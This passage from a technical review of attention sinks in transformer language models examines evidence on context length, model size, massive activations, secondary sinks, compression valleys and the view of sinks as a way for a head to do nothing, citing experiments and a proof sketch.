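With a context length of 128, there were practically no sinks at the end of training. At longer lengths there were many more, and they generally developed faster until the effect levelled off. All five models reached similar validation losses. Barbero and colleagues take these results as a further sign that sinks "might be a necessary side effect" of training capable models on longer contexts. The similar losses show that the model with a context length of 128 wasn't simply badly trained, but they don't show that the other models needed their sinks, because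 all the long-context models had them.

The over-mixing explanation is about long texts, but the sink rate is measured on only the first 64 tokens of a text, so every model has the same small number of tokens to mix. The result therefore shows that training on long sequences teaches a model to attend to the first token even near the beginning of a text, but not that a model attends to it more when there is more text to mix.

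If anything, published models show the reverse. Khalil found in *The Singular Anchor* that, across GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, the first token receives the most attention in short texts and the least in computer code. Simple arithmetic and softmax dispersion may explain the effect of length. The effect of code is harder to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that the sink rate hardly varied across the 17 kinds of text in the Pile. But both findings may be correct, because a head can give the first token noticeably less attention and still exceed the sink-rate threshold.

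Changing the context length also changes the training data. Five billion tokens make up 39 million sequences of 128 tokens but only 2.4 million sequences of 2,048. The first 64 positions hold half of all tokens in the shorter sequences but only 3% in the longer ones. The models therefore differed in how often they were trained on the beginning of a sequence and in how much earlier text was available for a typical prediction, as well as in how much mixing they had to counteract.

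Chance is another concern, because Barbero and colleagues show one training curve per length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports three runs of the same eight-layer model that differed only in their random starting point. The first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention. That model was small and learned a retrieval task rather than ordinary language modelling, and a trend over five lengths is less likely to arise by chance than a difference between two runs. Still, the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

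### Longer contexts in larger models

Sun and colleagues repeated the length comparison on a much larger scale, training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. In some runs, they computed the loss only on predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 positions of context.

| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
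| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 | 30,634 |

In the first three rows, a context 16 times as long raised the sink rate by only four percentage points, with no increase between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. This doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller runs. Barbero and colleagues did not go beyond 2,048 tokens and saw the effect level off. Sun and colleagues did not test 128 tokens, the length at which sinks were almost absent. The larger models also trained on 20 times as much text. In the small models, sinks were still growing when training ended, so a longer context may mainly make sinks appear sooner. If so, the differences between lengths would shrink with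 further training.

The other four rows are a bigger challenge to the over-mixing explanation. If it is right, a model that makes all of its scored predictions deep inside a long text should need the most protection from mixing, but the sink rate fell from 46% to between 1% and 13%. Having fewer scored positions can't explain the drop, because the runs that end at 5,120 and 6,144 have about as many as the standard run.

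Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts. In their account, a head that specializes in nearby words uses the first token to avoid attending to distant ones. It isn't obvious why this would matter less late in a text, since a token at position 3,000 also depends on the words just before it and has far more distant tokens to ignore than a token at position 50. The account also fits poorly with the smaller runs, in which the model with a context length of 128 trained only on short contexts yet had almost no sinks.

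Another possibility is that the sinks moved, as in Gu and colleagues' run with five tokens left out of the loss. With more than 1,000 tokens left out, a sink could form in many more places, and a sink rate measured only at the first token would miss most of them. The massive activations, which usually accompany a sink, suggest that this happened. The largest in the run that scored positions 1,024 to 4,096 was ten times as large as in the standard run. But normalization can separate massive activations from sinks, so a large activation doesn't prove that a sink exists.

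Results from smaller models also suggest that measuring only the first token may be too narrow. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares versions of Pythia 410M trained with contexts of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. With the longer context, sinks were less concentrated on the first position. If sinks spread to other tokens as contexts grow, the first token's share could stay level or fall even though the model uses sinks as much as before.

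*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also changes which positions count toward the training loss. The eight-layer model gave the first token between 9% and 46% of its attention when it had to predict every token in the sequence. When only the position with the answer to a question counted, the first token received 5.1%, 4.6% and 5.0% in the three runs. The average was about a sixth of what it had been, with the same data and number of layers. Accuracy on the retrieval task hardly changed (32.0% with the full loss and 33.3% with the answer-only loss), so the sink did not help the model retrieve information.

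The paper attributes the result to softmax, which makes a head distribute all of its attention at every position where the model has to produce an output. Over-mixing could also explain it, because tokens must stay distinct if each has to predict the next one, while most can become alike if the model only answers a single question. Either way, depth and length alone don't determine the strength of a sink, because both were the same in the two sets of runs.

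### Model size in the Llama 3.1 family

To test the effect of size, Barbero and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which presumably had similar training. They measured the sink rate on 170 prompts with a threshold of 0.8. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the average number of heads per layer that stay below the threshold.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Sink rate | Heads below threshold, per layer |
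|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 27.8 |

The sink rate rises with model size, as Barbero and colleagues predicted. In the ten-layer example of the previous section, the attention left for ordinary tokens had to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If we use the share of heads below the threshold as a rough proxy for that attention, it should fall from 54% in the 8B model to about 22% in the 70B model and 14% in the 405B model. The actual shares are 27% and 22%. The prediction is fairly close for the 70B model but overstates the drop for the 405B model, which has over 50% more layers than the 70B model but a sink rate less than five points higher.

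The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model but the same number below the threshold (last column). Another possible explanation is that a layer can use only so many heads at a time, so the wider model has more left over. This would raise the sink rate even if there were no need to limit mixing.

Larger Llama models are both wider and deeper, so comparing them can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. Sun and colleagues varied width alone, raising the number of heads per layer from 8 to 32 while keeping the size of each head the same. The sink rate rose modestly, from 37% to 46%.

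When Sun and colleagues instead divided the same total capacity into more heads, the sink rate fell from 52% with 16 large heads to 11% with 512 very small ones. The sensitivity bound grows with the number of heads, so on its own it would suggest that the model with 512 heads needs sinks the most. Sun and colleagues think that a small head lacks the room to keep the first token's key separate from the other keys. The result doesn't affect the Llama comparison, since all three models have heads of the same size, but it shows that the terms in the bound are a poor guide to where sinks appear.

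The trend also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in five families and found that the sink rate clearly rose with size only in Pythia. Llama 3 8B was already at 99%, so a larger model could hardly have a higher rate. In the Llama 2 family, the rate was 92.5% for the 7B model and 91.7% for the 13B model, even though the larger model has 40 layers and the smaller one has 32. A stricter threshold can reveal differences among heads that all exceed 0.3, so the Llama 3.1 result may well be real. If so, it would mean that sinks get stronger with size, not that more heads have them.

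Larger models also perform better, so the sink rate may rise with quality rather than depth. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text of their 7B model to 200 billion tokens, perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5 and the sink rate rose from 46% to 63%. Poorly chosen learning rates lowered the sink rate. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that across comparable training runs, higher sink rates went along with better results on standard tests. But the packing runs had sink rates from 28% to 91% at the same loss, so quality and sink rate are at most loosely related.

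### Depth on its own

A deeper model could also have a higher sink rate because the lowest layers make up a smaller part of it, if those layers have few sinks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks three models with about 1 billion parameters through training and finds no sinks in the first two layers of any of them. In Pythia 1B, the first four layers never develop one. If the first four layers of the Llama 3.1 models also had no sinks, and the rate in all other layers stayed the same, going from 32 to 126 layers would raise the overall sink rate from 46% to 51%, only a small part of the observed increase.

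In all three models, sinks began in the middle layers and spread outwards, although one might expect them to begin in the lowest layer that can have them and spread upwards as mixing accumulates. In Pythia 1B, they appeared about 2% of the way through training, at the same time in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. The paper suggests that sinks form where tokens are already exchanging a lot of information. That would fit the over-mixing explanation, but the paper doesn't test it by changing the amount of mixing. Barbero and colleagues, however, note that the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models look more active than the rest, meaning that their sinks are weaker. The layers that develop sinks first need not end up with the strongest ones, and the models and measures also differ.

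No published study seems to have compared sink rates in language models that differ only in their number of layers, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. The closest is *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which varies depth from 3 to 20 layers but uses transformers that predict a number instead of the next word. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each output token draws on each input token. As depth increased, the output tokens drew on the inputs in increasingly similar proportions, which is the kind of mixing the theory describes. The experiment did not measure sink rates, so we don't know whether the deeper models formed stronger sinks. The models explained between 68% and 70% of the variation in the data at every depth, so the additional mixing did little harm on this task.

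## How the first token becomes the sink, and why middle layers compress (2024–2026)

The over-mixing explanation describes what a sink does for a model but doesn't explain how a particular token becomes the sink. The causal mask makes the first token a convenient choice, but a head computes its scores from vectors, so something in the first token's vector must distinguish it from the others. Several studies have traced how this happens, and in most models it involves a massive activation.

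### Massive activations

The term "massive activations" comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). It refers to a few entries of a token's vector that become 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as typical entries, usually on the BOS token or on a delimiter. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026), that paper also found that these values hardly depend on the text, that they work like bias terms the model can't do without, and that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Nicola Cancedda (2024) reported that the BOS token's vector lies in a "dark subspace", a set of directions that have little effect on the predicted next word.

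Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations in Qwen3 4B begin at layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7, the normalization step before the feed-forward network amplifies the first token much more than the rest, because the token's larger entries coincide with the ones this step scales up most. The feed-forward network then amplifies it further, until its vector is hundreds or thousands of times as large as those of the other tokens. Residual connections carry the result through the later layers, and sinks appear in layer 8.

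Qwen3 4B has no BOS token, so its first token varies from text to text. But after layer 7, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. An arbitrary first token can therefore give later tokens the kind of fixed vector that a BOS token provides in other models.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, rather than in a single layer as some other models do. In Gemma 7B, the BOS vector is long from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrink instead.

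### Why the first token stands out

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the feed-forward network responds to the lack of averaging at the first token, where each head's output is just that token's own value vector.

Averages vary less than the things they average. If the values of different tokens vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a head's output for token $i$ is

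$$\operatorname{Var}(z_i)=\sigma^2\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^2$$

The variance of the attention output is $\sigma^2$ for the first token. If attention is evenly spread, it is $\sigma^2/i$ for the token at position $i$, so the standard deviation falls to half its initial value by the fourth token and a quarter by the sixteenth. Most tokens' outputs are therefore close to the overall average, while the first token's can be far from it.

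Li and colleagues measured this in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B, just before sinks appear, and found that variation drops sharply after the first position. They used sequences of random tokens because a BOS token has the same value in every text, so its variance would be zero. This suggests that the cause is more precisely an output's distance from the average than its variance. A feed-forward network processes one vector at a time, so its response can depend on how far that vector lies from the average but not on how much it would vary across texts. A BOS token's output may lie far from the average even though it never changes.

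Kiya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after ruling out another candidate, rotary position embedding (RoPE). Most current models use RoPE to mark position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sink rate fell only from 92% to 91%, and none of the other four models showed a substantial drop. The test changed only the key, so it doesn't exclude every influence of RoPE. But RoPE doesn't rotate the token vectors themselves, so a feed-forward network in such a model can recognize the first position only by what attention has just added to the vector.

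### From an unusual vector to a high score

Li and colleagues traced the first token through Llama 2 7B. The output matrix $W_O$ preserves the difference between the first token and the others, partly because its larger weights tend to fall on the entries where the first token varies most. In the feed-forward network of layer 1, a few neurons have exceptionally large weights. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the rest. It adds almost all its output to a few entries of the token's vector, especially entry 2533.

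When the next layer normalizes this vector, entry 2533 is 263 times the average size of an entry. Normalization then removes most of what made one first token different from another. For example, (200, 1, −1, 2) and (200, −3, 2, 0) become (2.00, 0.01, −0.01, 0.02) and (2.00, −0.03, 0.02, 0), which are practically the same. If $c$ is the dominant entry, the first token's key is therefore approximately

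$$k_1\approx\pm\sqrt{D}\,\gamma_c\,(W_K)_c$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in a token's vector, $\gamma_c$ is a learned scaling factor of the normalization, and $(W_K)_c$ is the row of the key matrix that corresponds to entry $c$. The key is thus almost a constant. In heads where it lines up with the main direction of the queries, nearly every token gives the first token a positive score. This is how the key comes to work as a bias, as Gu and colleagues had described.

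The same approximation holds for the value, with the value matrix in place of the key matrix. This explains how the first token can have a very large vector but a very small value norm. Only one row of the value matrix has to be small, and keeping it small during training has little effect on the values of other tokens.

Massive activations don't always come first, though. *Before Attention Sinks Form* examines 50 prompts in Qwen3. The extreme activation appears at layer 6 in all of them. In 40 prompts the sink forms at layer 7, as expected, but in the other 10 it forms at layer 3, before the extreme activation exists. (The paper counts a sink as formed once half of a layer's heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention.)

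The same paper finds that the way differences between tokens are distributed over directions helps predict a sink two to three layers before it forms, even among prompts compared at the same layer of the same model. Measures of extreme activations account for only part of this signal. Changing the distribution directly also changed later sinks, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The same kind of change weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The massive activation is evidently the usual way a sink forms, but something else can produce one too.

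### Creating a sink at another position

If the first token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself, any other token with the same restriction should become one too. Kiya and colleagues tested this by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer, while later tokens attended as usual. Each text had 64 tokens and no BOS token. The table gives the sink rates for both positions.

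| Model | 16th token, normal | 16th token, isolated | First token, normal | First token, with 16th isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

In the first four models, the isolated token became a sink in about half of the heads or more. The first token remained a sink in most of the heads where it had been one, so many heads must have divided their attention between the two. At the threshold of 0.3, both tokens can count as sinks in the same head. At 0.5, the sixteenth token in Llama 2 7B was a sink in only 1% of heads.

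Isolating the token only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the full effect, while isolating it only in middle or late layers produced almost none. This fits the idea that an early feed-forward network has to amplify the difference.

Mistral 7B responded weakly, but it also has few sinks on the first token unless that token is BOS. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token, BOS was still a sink in 64% of Mistral's heads, while the ordinary token now in first position was a sink in 17%. In Llama 2 7B, the rates were 76% for BOS and 92% for the token in first position. A sink can therefore depend on the BOS token itself, on the effects of being first, or on both, and in Mistral it depends mainly on the token.

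Li and colleagues isolated a single token in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and also obtained a new sink. In a further experiment they left the attention pattern alone and changed the token's attention output $o$ directly. With $\mu$ for the average value vector in that layer, they replaced $o$ with

$$o'=\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)$$

The token received more attention as $\lambda$ grew. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not create a sink, so Li and colleagues conclude that variance matters rather than length.

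More exactly, the direction of the output matters. Suppose the average output $\mu$ is (4, 0), the token's output $o$ is (4, 1) and $\lambda$ is 10. The changed output is then (4, 10), which points mainly in the direction in which the token differs from the average. Multiplying $o$ by $\lambda$ instead gives (40, 10), which points mainly along the average. An ordinary token's output is close to $\mu$, so multiplying it mainly lengthens the part along the average. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the feed-forward network responds to an unusual direction.

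Isolation may not be necessary. If a text repeats one token, every token can attend to all the earlier ones, but averaging identical values gives the same value. Kiya and colleagues found that such a text produces massive activations at every position in Llama 3.2 3B. No sink forms, because attention spreads over tokens that all look like a first token.

They then inserted one different token. If it comes third, the first two tokens still receive an unmixed value, and every token from the third onwards receives a mixture. In this case, massive activations in Llama 3.2 3B appeared mainly on the first two tokens. The first token's sink rate was 69%, compared with 80% when the different token came second and only the first token received an unmixed value. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates were 2% and 67%. This wider gap is expected if two equally good sinks share the attention.

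Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B behaved similarly. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B and almost absent in Pythia 1B, where the sink rate stayed below 1%. Pythia is harder to explain because isolating a token worked well in that model. Either isolation does more than keep the value unmixed, or a text that repeats one word is too unlike Pythia's training data to be a fair test.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

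Unlike these models, GPT-2 has learned position vectors, which give the first feed-forward network direct information about position, and its queries include a learned bias $b$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ therefore contains the term $b\cdot k_j$, which is the same for every token $i$. If $k_1$ points in the direction of $b$, this term raises every token's score for the first token.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2 model, the first feed-forward network turns the first token's position vector into a signal with three extremely large entries. The key matrices convert these entries into a key closely aligned with the query bias, while the keys for other positions tend to point away from it. They then changed one component at a time and measured, across 300 texts of 40 tokens, how much attention the tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token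 in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 1.7% |
| All position vectors removed | 9.9% |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 28.3% |
| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 3.5% |
| Original position directions of tokens 1 and 2 swapped at the same stage | 55.7% |
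| Key weights for the three large entries set to zero | 36.7% |
| Key weights for three random entries set to zero | 56.3% |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 56.1% |

The sink depends on the position and not on the word, since removing the word's vector has no effect. It also depends on how the feed-forward network transforms the position vector, since swapping the original position directions after that network has no effect either. Gu and colleagues did move the sink in GPT-2 XL by swapping position vectors, but this is consistent because they made the swap before any layer had processed the vectors.

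One row counts against the idea that an unmixed value creates the sink. When the first token is given the second position vector instead of its own, it still attends only to itself, but its sink almost disappears. In this model, a token attending only to itself is clearly not enough to create a sink. GPT-2 probably never needed to learn the indirect route, since its position vectors identify the first token from the start.

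Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component of this circuit dispensable in the sense that other architectures form sinks without it, not that GPT-2 could do without it. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without position encodings or without feed-forward networks. So no single circuit produces all sinks, and a change that removes the sink from one architecture may have no effect in another.

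They infer that sinks meet a computational need, which training satisfies with whatever components are available. It seems unlikely that different architectures would arrive at the same pattern by accident. But the need itself can't be identified from this inference, since preventing over-mixing and giving a head a way to do nothing would both fit.

### Sinks that form in the middle layers

The first token isn't always the only sink. In Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, the eleventh token of one text also had a massive activation. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, call such tokens primary sinks if they become sinks in the same early layer as the BOS token and remain sinks for as long. They also found what they call secondary sinks, which form in the middle layers and may disappear before the final layer.

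The main example is DeepSeek-14B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, solving problems from a mathematics competition. In one solution, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behave normally up to layer 22. A feed-forward network then gives each of them a very long vector that points in almost the same direction as the BOS token's. From that layer on, they have small key and value norms like the BOS token and attract attention, though less than it does. Secondary sinks like these last between 2 and 22 layers, and those with longer vectors last longer and attract more attention.

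A token at position 1,120 has taken in information from many others, so an unmixed value can't explain why it becomes a sink. Wong and colleagues found that the feed-forward network converts several different input directions into the same sink direction. The affected tokens mostly carry little meaning. By layer 19 they already cluster separately from similar tokens that never become sinks, so earlier layers must have prepared the change.

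The vectors of sinks in the middle of a text take on a direction very close to that of the BOS token. This matters for over-mixing because such a sink could otherwise pass on information from the tokens before it. Once a single direction dominates its vector, normalization removes most of that information, just as it removes most differences between one first token and another.

Only some models have secondary sinks. Wong and colleagues tested 11 model families and list six with secondary sinks, all from the Qwen series. They found none in Llama 3.1, CodeLlama or Phi-4. Their list leaves out the DeepSeek models, although one of them is the paper's main example. Secondary sinks were absent or very weak in small base models and became more common after further training on mathematics. The researchers take this as a sign that secondary sinks support reasoning, but they did not test whether removing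 the sinks makes a model reason worse.

In DeepSeek-14B, secondary sinks appear where the BOS sink is weakest, and Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks compensate for that weakness. If so, a sink rate based on the first token alone underestimates how much attention goes to sinks in the middle of the network, at least on long texts.

### Compression valleys

The measured variety among a text's token vectors often falls sharply after the first few layers and recovers near the end. This dip in the middle layers is called a compression valley. It seems to contradict the over-mixing explanation, because if sinks keep tokens distinct, tokens shouldn't look most alike in the layers with the strongest sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, whose authors include Barbero, traces both the sinks and the valleys to massive activations.

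The measure of variety is an entropy. Write the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, and let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be its singular values, the strengths of the independent directions in which the vectors extend. Then

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one direction, and it is highest if they spread evenly over many.

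The paper's main theorem states that one very long vector forces this entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. Let $a$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the direction of the BOS vector. Then

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+aR\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_1\ge\frac{M+aR}{M+R}$$

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that the tokens can have along any single direction. Along the direction of the BOS vector, the BOS token contributes $M$ to that total and the other tokens contribute $aR$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M + aR$. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, then $p_1$ is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, however the other tokens are arranged.

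To test this in practice, the paper tracks the BOS vector's length, the entropy and the sink rate through the layers of six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Layer-to-layer changes in the BOS vector's length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy, averaged over the models. Their correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. Single prompts in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. In two Pythia models, the long BOS vector, the low entropy and the sinks all appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

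The experiment described in the previous section, which removes the BOS token's massive activations, supports a causal link. In Llama 3 8B, the BOS vector is normally about 100 times as long as the others. With the massive activations removed, it stayed within twice their length, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sinks vanished too, but the paper reports that in some other models they persisted even though the compression had gone. Together with the early sinks in Qwen3, this suggests that massive activations are tied more closely to compression than to sinks.

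### Low entropy with distinct tokens

The theorem also shows why compression need not conflict with over-mixing. A text of 100 tokens could have vectors all at right angles to each other, which makes them as distinct as possible. If the first has a length of 1,000 and the others each have a length of 10, then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 99 times 100, or 9,900. The first token's direction is the strongest and accounts for 1,000,000 of 1,009,900, or 99% of the total squared length.

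The table compares this text with one whose other 99 tokens are identical, and with one whose first token has an ordinary length.

| First token | Other 99 tokens | Share of strongest direction | Entropy, all tokens | Entropy without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1,000 | All at right angles | 99% | 0.14 bits | 6.63 bits |
| Length 1,000 | All identical | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| Length 10 | All at right angles | 1% | 6.64 bits | 6.63 bits |

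When the first token is very long, the entropy of the whole text is almost the same whether the other tokens are completely distinct or completely collapsed. The last column shows the difference. A compression valley measured over all tokens therefore indicates that one token is very long, but gives almost no information about whether the rest have become alike.

The numbers in the first row are close to those of a real model, Llama 3 8B. In both, the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others. The entropy in the first row is 2% of its maximum, which matches the 0.02 measured in Llama 3 8B if the paper's entropies are shares of the maximum. They probably are, since the paper labels them as normalized, although it gives them in bits.

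Li and colleagues describe a related fall in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as a collapse of the representations into a small subspace. Their measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of an entropy based on unsquared singular values. A long token distorts it less than it would if the values were squared, but the objection still applies. In the example, lengthening the first token from 10 to 1,000 lowers the effective rank from 100 to about 20, though no other token has changed.

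Measuring the entropy without the first token would address this problem, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* does not report that measurement. Its closest result comes from an experiment that removed the massive activations from Llama 3 8B. All the vectors then had similar lengths, so the entropy mostly reflected the ordinary tokens. Those tokens were clearly not identical, but the model no longer had its sinks. A test of over-mixing would compare the entropy of these tokens with that of the ordinary tokens in the intact model. If sinks keep tokens distinct, the entropy should be higher in the intact model.

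### The mix–compress–refine proposal

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* combines these findings to propose that a language model processes text in three stages. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, heads attend broadly and tokens exchange information. Massive activations then appear, and most heads attend mainly to the sink until about 85% of the way through the network, while the feed-forward networks continue to process each token separately. In the last layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until the BOS vector is less than ten times their length, and many heads attend to specific nearby positions, such as the previous token.

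On this view, the model avoids over-mixing by mixing early and then largely stopping. The paper measures mixing by the average entropy of each token's attention weights, which falls from over 0.7 in the early layers to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appear. But this drop shows only that attention has become more concentrated. A head that attends sharply to one informative token also has low entropy, although it passes on a lot of information.

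The paper also tests how useful each layer's vectors are for different tasks. When it applies the model's final prediction step to earlier layers, perplexity falls from over 10,000 in the early layers to 10–25 at full depth, often most sharply near the end. Simple classifiers trained on a single layer's vectors do best at 25% to 75% of the depth. The paper takes this as a sign that compression helps classification by discarding irrelevant detail.

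The entropy can't support that interpretation, because it doesn't show that the ordinary tokens were compressed. The classifiers are better evidence. The BOS vector is the same in every text, so it can't help distinguish one text from another. The classifiers must be using information from the other tokens, which evidently keep it through the layers where the measured entropy is lowest.

The claim that mixing stops in the middle layers also fits some models better than others. In DeepSeek-14B, the BOS sink is weakest in those layers, and Barbero and colleagues thought the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models looked more active than the rest. Secondary sinks may compensate for the weak BOS sink in DeepSeek-14B, but Wong and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. Part of the disagreement may come from the paper's threshold of 0.3, at which a head that counts as having a sink can still give up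 to 70% of its attention to other tokens.

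## Sinks as a way for a head to do nothing (2024–2026)

The main rival to the over-mixing explanation focuses on the individual head rather than the whole stack of layers. On this view, many heads have a function that applies only to certain tokens, and they should output nothing at all others. Because softmax weights must sum to one, such a head needs a token it can attend to without changing anything. Clark and colleagues suggested this for BERT in 2019, but their evidence was indirect. Since 2024, researchers have tested the idea on small artificial tasks. In 2026, two papers proved that, under certain conditions, a softmax head must use a sink to output nothing.

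### Active and dormant heads

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained small transformers on a task called bigram-backcopy. Each text begins with a start token, and each later token usually depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from pairs of neighbouring characters in Shakespeare. The three most frequent of the 64 tokens in the vocabulary are triggers, and the token after a trigger is a copy of the token before it. If T is a trigger, for example, "q T" continues with q.

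At an ordinary token, the current token alone determines the odds for the next one, so the model needs no information from earlier tokens. At a trigger, it needs the token one position back. A head can solve the task by attending to the previous token at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Guo and colleagues call a head active when it performs its function and dormant when nearly all of its attention goes to a sink.

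Guo and colleagues found the same three features in these one- to three-layer models as in large ones: a sink, a small value on the sink token, and an unusually large vector for that token. The sink and its small value can strengthen each other during training, which the researchers call mutual reinforcement. A token with a small value is a good place for surplus attention, and the more attention it receives, the more the model gains by shrinking its value further.

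They also found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, where its attention concentrates on the first token. This head switches between active and dormant depending on the type of text, whereas a head in the artificial task switches from one token to the next.

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B switches between two modes depending on the previous token. If that token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to BOS. Barbero and colleagues describe this as an "if-else" statement. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the largest value norm and BOS the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere, which they call an "approximate no-op". They add that the two modes may be this distinct only on familiar kinds of text, since softmax dispersion would eventually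 blur them as the text gets longer.

These are single heads, picked because they are easy to interpret. Súkeník and colleagues counted how many heads divide their attention mainly between the sink and the previous token, as a head for bigram-backcopy would. They required at least 60% of the attention to go to these two positions together and at least 10% to each. In GPT-2, 16% of heads met these thresholds, compared with 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 21% in Gemma 7B. Because the thresholds apply to average attention, the counts don't show that the heads switch between the two positions. A head that split its attention the same way for every token would also qualify. The counts exclude heads that copy from further back, which Súkeník and colleagues write are even more common.

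### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo, also the first author of the study of GPT-2's sink circuit, proved a theorem about a similar task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026). Each text is a BOS token followed by ordinary tokens and one trigger, which can appear anywhere after BOS. Three entries of each token's vector mark its type. The rest hold its content, which is zero for BOS and random for every other token.

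At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens from the second through the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. The table shows a made-up text of four tokens, each with two content entries.

| Token | Type entries (BOS, trigger, ordinary) | Content | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, BOS | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | All zeros |
| 2, ordinary | 0, 0, 1 | 0.4, −0.2 | All zeros |
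| 3, ordinary | 0, 0, 1 | −0.7, 0.6 | All zeros |
| 4, trigger | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.2, 0.2 |

The second and third tokens make the task difficult. The output at their positions must be zero, but the trigger must later average their content. If the model gave them values of zero, the trigger would have nothing to average. Only BOS can safely have a value of zero, because its content is never used.

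Ran-Milo's first theorem makes this precise for a model with one layer and one head. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible text. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a threshold $\eta$ such that if a softmax model's loss is at most $\eta$, then in all but a fraction $\delta$ of texts, every token other than the trigger gives BOS at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention.

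The proof first considers tokens before the trigger. Write $V$ for the value and output matrices combined.

1. BOS attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value is tiny: $\lVert Vx_1\rVert\le\eta$.
2. In a text that begins with BOS and an ordinary token $z$, the output at $z$ must also be close to zero. Subtracting the contribution of BOS leaves $\lVert\alpha_{22}Vz\rVert\le 2\eta$. In a longer text, the softmax denominator has more terms, so $z$ can only give itself less weight. A similar argument with three tokens shows that when another ordinary token attends to $z$, the weight times the value is at most $4\eta$ long.
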